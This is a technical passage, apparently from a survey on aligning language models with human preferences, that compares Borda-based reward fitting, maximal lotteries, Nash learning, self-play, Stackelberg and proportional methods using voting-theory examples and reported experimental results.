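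In Ana, Bob and Carla's three-colour cycle, every colour has a Borda score of 0.5, so the best-fitting rewards are all equal. If there is any penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities, training on these rewards leaves them unchanged. Without a penalty, every policy earns the same average reward, so the rewards don't determine which colour the model chooses.

Scores that are exactly tied in the population are rarely tied in a sample. If developers collect 100 independent votes on each pair, the estimated scores of all three colours are equal only about 0.4% of the time. More typically, red might beat blue by 69 to 31, blue beat green by 67 to 33, and green beat red by 65 to 35. Red's estimated score is then 0.52 and the others' are 0.49. The standard error of each score is about 0.033, so the 0.03 gap is no evidence that red is ahead.

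The fitted reward for red is nevertheless 0.08 higher than for the other two. If the colours start with equal chances, training with β = 1 gives red a 35% chance, which does little harm, but training with β = 0.01 gives it a 99.9% chance. Another sample from the same population could favour blue or green just as strongly.

A lopsided cycle can have a Borda winner. Kim and colleagues object that choosing it outright still fails to represent the group, because a single option can't reflect a lack of consensus. In the earlier cycle where red beat blue 90% of the time, red had the highest Borda score but lost 60% of its comparisons with green. A supporter of Borda can answer that any choice from a cycle goes against some majority, and that red at least lost narrowly to green and beat blue by a wide margin.

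### Pairs that nobody compared

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a three-option cycle to show that the winner can depend on which pairs the developers collected. (Their own method trains one policy to answer first and another to improve on its answer.) With the three colours, leaving out one pair at a time gives:

| Pairs compared | Order of the fitted rewards |
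|---|---|
| Red–blue and blue–green | Red, blue, green |
| Blue–green and green–red | Blue, green, red |
| Green–red and red–blue | Green, red, blue |

Each colour loses one contest, and it comes first when that contest is missing.

This can't be detected from how well the model fits the observed votes. In the first row, the model matches both observed contests exactly, with a win probability of 2/3 in each, but it predicts that red would beat green 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Collecting more votes on the same two pairs would not reveal the error.

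The Borda scores of red and green are also unknown here, because the two were never compared. Blue was compared with both and scores 0.5. If x is red's chance of beating green, red scores (2/3 + x)/2 and green scores (4/3 − x)/2. Red is the Borda winner if x is above 1/3, and green is if x is below 1/3. The data show only that blue can't be the sole winner.

Comparing one pair less often than the others can also distort the ranking. If developers compare red with green half as often as they compare the other pairs, the fitted reward for red is about 0.17 above blue's and 0.34 above green's, even with unlimited votes. Any shortfall in red-green comparisons, however small, puts red first.

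With three options, this has the same effect as changing the pool of rivals. For example, halving the number of red–green comparisons is equivalent to drawing both colours in each comparison from a pool that is half blue. Red does well against blue, so its score rises. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem for comparisons in which both responses come independently from the same distribution, which needn't be uniform. With four or more options, an uneven dataset may not correspond to any such distribution, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rewards follow Borda scores of any kind.

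One might try to avoid the reward model by averaging whatever results are available. But as *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out, it is ambiguous what a Borda ranking means when pairs are missing, and it may differ from the Bradley–Terry ranking even if that model is true. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the odds between any two of four options are given by their strengths:

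| Option | Strength | Opponents met | Average win rate in those contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | B | 53% |
| B | 9 | A and C | 65% |
| C | 2 | B and D | 42% |
| D | 1 | C | 33% |

A is the best option by either definition, but B has the highest average because A has faced only its strongest rival. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the right order here, but filling in missing contests requires an assumption, and the Bradley–Terry assumption rules out the cycles that cause the problem in the colour example.

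Missing pairs are normal in language-model training. When a model writes new responses for each comparison, each response is usually compared only once, so ten responses to a prompt cover only five of the 45 possible pairs.

### How the rivals affect the score

Even a complete matrix with no sampling error leaves a choice open, because a Borda score is an average over a particular set of rivals. In the example of five people choosing a colour, blue was the Condorcet winner and red the Borda winner. Suppose we draw rivals from a pool in which red, green and blue have shares r, g and b, and count a comparison of a colour with itself as a tie. Then

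red's score = 0.5r + 1.0g + 0.4b

blue's score = 0.6r + 0.6g + 0.5b.

The shares add up to 1, so red's lead over blue is 0.5g − 0.1. Red scores higher only if green makes up more than 20% of the pool.

Adding copies of red lowers green's share:

| Pool | Green's share | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each colour | 33% | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| One extra red | 25% | 0.600 | 0.575 |
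| Two extra reds | 20% | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Three extra reds | 17% | 0.567 | 0.583 |

Adding two copies of red produces a tie, and adding three makes blue the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about any colour. Red only ties with each new copy, while blue beats each one by 60 to 40. Extra copies of blue would also hurt red, and extra copies of green would help it.

Blue remains the Condorcet winner in every row. Copying blue itself would leave no Condorcet winner, because the two blues would tie.

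Copying an option can change the Borda winner even if the copied option is neither the old winner nor the new one. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three options, a, b and c, where a has the highest Borda score. Adding an exact copy of c makes b the winner, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. With the copy added, these results count twice in each option's average.

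Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, a criterion the Borda count fails. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. Removing one of them shouldn't change the result, except that a remaining clone can take the place of a winning one.

### Near-copies in language-model data

Language models tend to produce clones. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model often puts most of its probability for a given prompt on a few kinds of answer. Developers who sample many responses therefore get the same answer repeatedly, with different wording, order or length. The number of versions depends on the model and on how developers filter its output, so it is weak evidence of what people prefer.

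In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) looked for clones in data from an experiment on group deliberation. In each of 2,581 cases, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions on a topic such as climate change. In 36.5% of the cases, at least one pair of statements were clones, meaning that all five people ranked those two next to each other. With random rankings, 17.3% would be expected.

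If all five people rank the statements the same way, every pair of adjacent statements counts as clones, however different the wording. Delemazure notes that many of the cases were close to such agreement, so it doesn't follow that 36.5% of the cases contained near-identical statements.

Delemazure tested how much clones matter by removing options and checking whether the outcome changed. For comparison, the table includes Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Near-clones here are pairs of options that at least 80% of voters, but not all, ranked next to each other.

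| Data | Removal | Outcome unchanged under Borda | Outcome unchanged under Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | One of two perfect clones | 91% | 100% |
| Deliberation | One of two near-clones | 71% | 83% |
| Scottish council elections | One of two near-clones | 84% | 94% |

Borda is less stable in each row, but its 71% figure counts any change in which options tie for first place as a change in outcome. Ties are common with five voters, so the other 29% of cases aren't necessarily switches to an unrelated statement. In a third dataset, of figure-skating judges, removing a clone or near-clone never changed either rule's outcome, because there was usually a clear winner.

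Near-clones can also affect the winner under rules based on majorities. Suppose a beats both b and c by a single vote, and almost every voter ranks a next to b. If we remove a, its near-clone b should win, but b may lose to c. Delemazure uses such an example to prove that no rule that follows the majority when there are two options can be fully independent of near-clones.

### Giving crowded responses less weight

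If two responses are identical, developers can merge them before training. Near-copies are harder, because any cut-off for merging treats responses just inside it very differently from responses just outside it. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for gradual behaviour. They call a learning method *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

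- the new response and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other;
- no reward for an existing response changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data give the true win probabilities, because otherwise a new response could add useful information. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting fails even when the new response is an exact copy, as in the example with a, b and c.

Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The loss on each comparison is then multiplied by the weights of both responses. For example, suppose every possible response is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset contains three corners. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the weights as follows:

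| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-copy's weight comes from its neighbour at (1, 1). Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original response had alone, and the difference shrinks as the two move closer together.

The fitted rewards then rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts in proportion to its weight. If each of the three colours starts with a third of the weight, copies of red split red's third, so red keeps its lead of 0.633 to 0.567 however many copies are added. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones as long as each annotator gives similar responses similar rewards.

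Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward before near-copies were added, and art had the highest afterward. With the weighted method, the average rewards hardly changed. The experiment shows that near-copies can affect a neural reward model as well as a table of scores, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers about Paris might not divide so sharply by topic.

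The method needs a measure of similarity between responses. The Paris test used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. Such a measure can overstate or understate similarity. "Take the tablets with food" and "Don't take the tablets with food" may have similar embeddings, but a patient would not regard them as copies. The same advice written in two very different styles might have embeddings that are far apart.

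The method also needs a boundary for the space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube, and got similar results with other choices. But regions of equal volume may not contain the same number of sensible answers. A response unlike any other can get a large weight whether it is original or nonsensical.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance and space. The weights stop duplicates from changing the result much, but the original result may still have been wrong. If the chosen space gives green 15% of the weight, blue outscores red before anyone adds a copy.

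### Choosing the rivals on purpose

A defender of Borda can accept all this and say that developers should choose the distribution of rivals deliberately. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, provide a general version of the score:

weighted Borda(i) = [the sum of w(j) × P(i,j) over every option j],

where the weights w(j) add up to 1 and P(i,i) is one half. Equal weights give the same order as the usual Borda score. If there is a Condorcet winner c and all the weight is on c, then c has the highest score, and every other option's shortfall is exactly its Condorcet regret. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which option is c.

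This formula also shows when the choice of rivals makes no difference. An option c wins under every set of weights if it does at least as well as every other option against each rival. Otherwise, some option i does better than c against some rival j, and putting all the weight on j puts i ahead.

Suk and Agarwal assume that one option is the Borda winner whatever the choice of rivals when they prove their guarantee for Condorcet regret. No rival can do better against this option than the option does against itself, which is a tie, so no rival can beat it head to head. Such an option therefore can't exist when a cycle leaves every option with at least one defeat. In the three-colour cycle, any colour can be the Borda winner, given a suitable pool of rivals.

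Some pools still give the score a natural meaning. Suppose the rivals are the current model's answers, in the proportions users see them. A response's score is then the chance that a random user would prefer it to the answer they would have received. Near-copies should keep their full weight here, because users see that kind of answer more often. Reducing that weight would make the score a less accurate measure of improvement.

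But this score is measured against the model's current answers, so it changes as the model is trained. Suppose the model in the five-person example gives each colour a third of the time. Red has the highest score, so the developers train the model always to answer red. Against this new model, blue scores 0.6, so they switch to blue. Blue then scores 0.5 against itself while red and green score 0.4, so the developers stay with blue, the Condorcet winner.

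In the three-colour cycle, the top-scoring answer keeps changing as developers update the pool with the model's new answers. If the model always answers red, green has the highest score. Once it always answers green, blue does, and once it always answers blue, red does again. Developers can keep the original pool instead, but the winner then depends on what the old model produced. If they keep updating the pool and always switch to the top-scoring answer, they can settle only on an option that no other option beats.

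## What can be optimised when there is no Condorcet winner?

When every option loses to at least one other, developers can choose the option that beats the most others, return a set of options, or choose at random with probabilities calculated from the comparisons. Most recent methods for language models use the last approach.

### Copeland winners and winning sets

A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options, so at least one always exists. But Dudík and colleagues point out that a Copeland winner can lose badly to an option that isn't one. Their example has five options, and each entry here is the row option's chance of beating the column option:

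| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 2 |
| B | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | 0.75 | 3 |
| E | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 1 |

D is the only Copeland winner and has the highest Borda score, yet A beats it three times out of four. Picking A, B or C with equal probability does better, because it breaks even against each of those three and beats D and E slightly more than half the time.

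Clones can also change the Copeland winner. In the three-colour cycle, each colour wins one contest, so all three are Copeland winners. If someone adds a copy of red, green beats both reds and becomes the only Copeland winner, although nobody has changed their mind about any colour.

Another approach is to return every option with a reasonable claim to be best. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, but it can be too large to help, and in the example above it contains all five options. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, mentions two other sets, the bipartisan set for matrices in which every contest is all or nothing, and the essential set for other matrices. Each contains the options that can have a positive probability in a maximal lottery, which in this example are only A, B and C. A system that has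 to give one answer can use the lottery's probabilities to choose from the set.

### Deriving the maximal lottery

Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and a randomly chosen person then says which of the two is better. The loser pays the winner one point. If the players name i and j, the first player's average gain is the margin

m(i,j) = P(i,j) − P(j,i).

A 60–40 contest has a margin of 0.2, and two players who name the same option break even. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game.

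Now let the players choose at random, with any probabilities they like. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that each player has a strategy that guarantees some average result, and that the two guarantees add up to zero. Both players face the same game, so their guarantees must be equal, which means that both are zero. There is therefore a set of probabilities p(i) that at least breaks even whatever the opponent names:

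[the sum of p(i) × m(i,j) over every option i] ≥ 0 for every option j.

When there is no Condorcet winner, one can instead look for a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over the options that wins at least half the time on average against any single option. One exists for any finite preference matrix, with or without cycles, and linear programming finds its probabilities efficiently. In a game where two players each choose an option and the preferred option wins, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to use the lottery, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all its probability on that option.

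Brandt gives an example with three options:

| | vs a | vs b | vs c | Borda score | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 1/6 |
| b | 0 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c | 5/6 | 1/3 | – | 7/12 | 1/2 |

Here a beats b by a margin of 1, b beats c by 1/3, and c beats a by 2/3. A lottery always breaks even against itself, so if it uses all three options, it must break exactly even against each one:

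- against a, p(c) × 2/3 = p(b) × 1;
- against b, p(a) × 1 = p(c) × 1/3;
- against c, p(b) × 1/3 = p(a) × 2/3.

The lottery chooses b twice as often as a, and c three times as often as a, because each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Borda's rule instead ties a and c and ranks b last.

(People with consistent rankings couldn't produce this matrix. Everyone prefers a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, so at least two thirds would have to prefer a to c, but only one sixth do. It could come from contests between game-playing programs, which are one of Brandt's applications.)

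In the uneven colour cycle, red beat blue 90% of the time, blue beat green 60% of the time and green beat red 60% of the time. Red is the Borda winner, but the same formula gives a lottery that picks green with probability 2/3, and red and blue with probability 1/6 each. If red's win over blue becomes unanimous, green's probability rises to 5/7 and red's falls to 1/7, even though red has done better. Kim and colleagues list such violations of monotonicity as a weakness of maximal lotteries that Borda's rule doesn't share.

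Maximal lotteries have other advantages. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and neither does removing an option that the lottery never picks. They also satisfy a version of Young's consistency condition, which means that a lottery that is maximal for two separate groups is also maximal for the combined group. This is useful when developers want to merge preference datasets.

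### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can give far too many responses to list in a matrix. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore play the game between whole policies. They first train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

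maximise over π [the minimum over π′ of P(π,π′)].

For one prompt and a finite list of responses, the game's solution is a maximal lottery. In practice, both players are also penalised, with strength τ, for moving away from the starting model, which makes the solution unique.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps, with η as the step size:

1. **Build an opponent.** Raise the current policy's probability for each response to the power 1 − ητ, multiply by the starting model's probability to the power ητ, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
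2. **Score the responses.** Find each response's average chance of beating the opponent's responses.
3. **Update the policy.** Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η × score), and rescale again.

With suitable step sizes, the policy after T rounds is within 8/[τ²(T + 1)] of the solution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For τ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.08. The bound applies to the latest policy, so earlier ones don't need to be stored. The practical version samples one response from the current policy and another from an approximate mixture of the current and starting policies. It then makes the first response more or less likely depending on how the preference model compares the two.

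Munos and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The results depended heavily on the opponent:

| Weight on the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 1 (the starting model alone) | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues say that the test wasn't meant to show that Nash learning is better. The reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality, and 59.8% was the best result from several settings. Against the starting model, RLHF won 99.0% of comparisons and the best Nash setting won 98.2%.

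In a newer test by Pásztor and colleagues, a small language model trained with Nash-MD beat a version trained with RLHF 60.7% of the time. They compared the two using a preference model fitted to the training dataset, and this choice may favour methods that optimise such a model directly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the Nash objective to models that generate images.

Nash learning is also less sensitive than reward modelling to which pairs the developers compare. A preference model estimates P(i,j) directly, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, comparing red with green half as often as the other pairs doesn't change the target. But the model's estimate for a pair nobody compared is still a guess.

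### Learning by self-play

Dudík and colleagues proposed finding the lottery by running two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that one copy is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two identical copies that start with the same policy make the same update in every round.

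Their objective is again the maximal lottery, here over policies that produce trajectories. The training loop is short:

1. The policy produces a new trajectory.
2. A judge or preference model compares it with a stored list of the policy's recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100 of them. Its win rate is its reward.
3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy, with the reward divided equally among the steps.
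4. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one on the list.

Self-play is similar to what the developers did when they kept switching to the top-scoring colour and went round the three-colour cycle forever, but it makes smaller changes. The policy may still cycle, but the average of all the policies approaches the maximal lottery. In the colour example, that average policy chooses each colour a third of the time.

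Brandt describes a similar process in a population. In a simulation of the a, b, c example, 3,000 individuals all started as type a. In 98% of rounds, two of them met and the loser switched to the winner's type. In the other 2%, one individual switched to a random type. The average mix of types over 300,000 rounds approached the maximal lottery, although no individual was calculating it.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on three groups of simulated judges whose combined preferences formed a cycle over three options. Across a range of group sizes, self-play found the lottery almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually converged on a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot under a rule where each position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and points further from the centre are preferred. The robot learned to keep moving in a circle.

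When they flipped some of the preference labels at random, self-play matched the reward-model method on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy labels, and their version of self-play had no such model. They did not test language models. (The paper likens reward-based RLHF to choosing a Copeland winner, but its formula adds up margins, which is Borda's rule.)

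### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues let the second player see the first player's answer before replying. In game theory, this is a Stackelberg game, and the players are the Leader and the Follower. Without penalties for moving away from the starting model, the Leader's objective is

maximise over y [the minimum over y′ of P(y,y′)].

The Leader therefore picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, and does not need to randomise. In Brandt's example, each option's win rate against its strongest rival is 1/6 for a, 0 for b and 1/3 for c, so the Leader picks c. The Follower replies with b, which beats c. If the user asks for another improvement, the Follower gives a, which beats b.

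One language model can play both roles. As Leader, it receives only the user's prompt. As Follower, it also receives the Leader's answer and a request to improve it. Each round of training adjusts the Leader and the Follower to beat each other more often. In the best setting, the Follower's learning rate was five times the Leader's, so that it could keep up with changes in the Leader's answers.

In the same test as above, the Leader was level with Nash-MD, beating it 50.3% of the time. The Follower beat the starting model 80.0% of the time, RLHF 65.6% and Nash-MD 59.4%. The Follower had the advantage of generating a second answer, but a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. When Pásztor and colleagues asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the new versions beat the old ones only 49.3% of the time. The Follower improved on Nash-MD's answers 60.0% of the time.

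They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares models' answers. A version of the same starting model trained with DPO provides a comparison, although its training used answers and feedback from stronger models:

| | Win rate, adjusted for length | Plain win rate | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
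| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The Follower beat DPO only after an adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers. It also followed checkable instructions less well than the starting model.

Pásztor and colleagues argue that the Follower helps users who reject an answer and ask for another. In the three-colour cycle, a user whose favourite is red has a 56% chance of seeing it within two random draws and a 70% chance within three. With a Leader and a Follower, the chances are 67% and 100%, because the answers go round the cycle. A system that drew at random but never repeated a rejected colour would do just as well. With real responses, though, it would need to recognise near-copies of rejected answers.

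### Sharing probability among groups

A maximal lottery can give zero probability to an option that a large minority ranks first. In the example of five people choosing a colour, blue is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery always picks blue, even though two people rank red first. Kim and colleagues instead want each option's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks i first also prefers i to every rival, so the share of first choices for i can't exceed

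u(i) = the smallest value of P(i,j) over every other option j.

Kim and colleagues give each option a probability proportional to u(i). In the colour example, u is 0.4 for red, 0 for green and 0.6 for blue, which happen to be the shares of first choices. The method therefore picks red 40% of the time and blue 60%.

This aim conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. Blue would need a probability of 1, which leaves none for red's supporters. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter β, unrelated to the penalty in RLHF, that adjusts the balance:

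π(i) is proportional to u(i) × e^(βu(i)).

At β = 0, this is the proportional rule. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the option with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it is the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, which an unpenalised Stackelberg Leader would also choose. For language models, the first stage of training learns u from the comparisons, and the second trains the policy to follow the formula.

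Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often the chosen film beat a random one, and the smallest ratio of a film's probability of being chosen to its share of first choices. A ratio of 1 would mean perfect proportionality.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
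| Proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

With a large β, the method matched RLHF's win rate, but the ratio fell to zero. Proportional representation lowers the win rate a lot here because the method often has to pick films that only a small group likes best. But it also leaves a group less to gain by lying about its rankings. A group that lied could raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the proportional method with β = 1.

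The trade-off was less clear for language models. In a test with simulated opinions about colours, raising β from 0 to 1 increased the win rate over the starting model from 61.6% to 84.3%, close to DPO's 85.7%. It also lowered the ratio from 0.088 to 0.0003. In a test on writing style, the proportional method won 84.0% of comparisons with a ratio of 0.50, and DPO won 84.8% with a ratio of 0.38. But GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers by style, so the second test did not measure real people's opinions.

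### Long tasks

Comparing whole trajectories is hard when a task lasts thousands of steps, so Colaço Carr and colleagues (ICML 2026) compare individual moments instead. A moment z is a state and the action taken in it. In their model, the Markov decision contest, a margin M(z,z′) measures how strongly the user prefers z to z′, and these margins can form cycles.

Let x(z) be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in moment z, and x′(z) the share for a rival policy. A policy is optimal if, against every rival,

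[the sum of x(z) × x′(z′) × M(z,z′) over all pairs of moments] ≥ 0.

A policy is optimal if a random moment from its run does at least as well on average as a random moment from any other policy's run. If M is a difference in rewards, this is the same as maximising average reward. When the margins are cyclic, the optimal policy may divide its time among several kinds of behaviour, as a lottery divides probability among alternatives.

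Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, can do as well as one that bases each action on everything that has happened so far. The more complicated policy would be very hard to store or learn. The criterion depends only on the long-run shares of time, and a stationary policy can reproduce any shares that a more complicated one achieves. Suppose the complicated policy spends 40% of its time in some state, and turns left there for 30% of its total time. The stationary policy turns left with probability 3/4 whenever it reaches that state. Doing the same for every state gives it the same long-run shares. The proof assumes that every fixed rule for choosing actions eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

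The same idea makes the problem much smaller. With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to assign one action to each state, and a standard game solver would treat each as a separate strategy. But the possible shares of time must satisfy only one equation per state, requiring the policy to enter the state as often as it leaves. Colaço Carr and colleagues use these equations to write a linear program with 51 variables and 91 constraints for this case. In general, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of states times the number of actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

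The Hedged Policy Iteration algorithm is designed for larger problems. In each round, it runs the current policy, scores each moment against random moments from the same run, estimates the long-term effect of each action, and shifts probability toward the better actions. At the end, it trains a policy to reproduce the average behaviour across all rounds.

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared their method with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps, with ten runs of each. The new method's 95% interval for learning efficiency was above or overlapping self-play's in 12 of the 13 tasks. They conclude that their method is significantly more efficient, but that figure is weak evidence because it counts overlaps as successes. Eleven of the tasks used ordinary rewards, so only two had cyclic preferences. In one, a robot arm had to keep tracing a circle,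 and in the other, a walking robot had to divide its time equally among three features.

### How much welfare can be lost?

None of these methods can measure exactly how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average reward the methods can lose as a result. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results in their survey.

Each person has a reward between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between i and j according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

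chance of choosing i = σ(η × [r(i) − r(j)]).

Here η measures how reliably people choose the response they like better (it is not a step size). With η = 20, a person whose rewards for two responses differ by 0.1 picks the better one 88% of the time. The *distortion* of a policy is the best achievable average reward divided by the policy's own average reward, in the worst case among all populations that could have produced the comparisons. A distortion of 10 means that users might get only a tenth of the best achievable average reward.

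For large η, and leaving out smaller terms, the bounds are:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty, which picks the Borda winner | At least η, and at most of order η² |
| Nash learning without a penalty | At most η/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least η/2 |

Therefore, no method that learns from this kind of data can give a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning, and the guarantee for RLHF is at least twice as bad. When training penalises moving away from the starting model, Nash learning still has the best possible worst-case guarantee, provided that the comparison is with policies that move no further from that model.

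An example shows why even Nash learning can lose so much average reward. Suppose there are two responses and η = 20. For 40% of people, the first is worth 1 and the second 0. For the other 60%, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.1. People in the first group nearly always choose the first response, and those in the second group choose the second response 88% of the time, so the second response wins about 53% of comparisons. Nash learning and RLHF both choose the second response, which gives an average reward of 0.06, while the first would have given 0.4.

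These bounds describe the worst case, so they don't show that Nash learning gives people more of what they want in a typical dataset.

### Objections

A maximal lottery may give different answers to two people who ask the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues think is undesirable where users need consistency and reliability. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness already, but a lottery can mix answers that differ in substance. The number of options it mixes depends on the data. Brandt reports that for many kinds of random matrices, a maximal lottery uses half of the options on average. In more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the search data, the lottery never used more than five options, and in the vast majority it used one or three.

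Adding an exact copy of an option to a maximal lottery doesn't change the other options' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original. Suppose red beats blue by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks red. Someone then adds a slightly different red that beats the original by 50.1% to 49.9% but loses to blue by the same margin. The three options now form a cycle with equal margins, and blue's probability rises from zero to a third. People lose little on average because blue and red were almost tied, but the system's answers change a lot.

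Even without clones, Nash learning without a penalty changes as abruptly as RLHF does near a tie between two options. Kim and colleagues' proportional method would change smoothly there, but it is vulnerable to exact copies. In the five-person colour example, adding a copy of red that ties with the original gives each red a u of 0.4 and raises red's combined probability from 40% to 57%.

During training, a reward model can score a single response, while a preference model needs at least two responses to the same prompt, and more to estimate a win rate accurately. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that exact sampling from a mixture like Nash-MD's opponent is hard in practice. Munos and colleagues use an approximation, and Stackelberg learning avoids the mixture but needs a second, longer prompt for the Follower. Kim and colleagues say their two-stage method needs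 about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

Nash learning offers little gain if cycles are rare. Most of the elections and surveys described earlier had a Condorcet winner, and so did most prompts in the study of professional designers. In such cases, Nash learning without a penalty picks that winner. This can still change the answer, since RLHF would pick red in the five-person colour example and Nash learning would pick blue. But developers can find the Condorcet winner without a game if they have enough annotators per pair to train an ordinary reward model on reliable majority labels.
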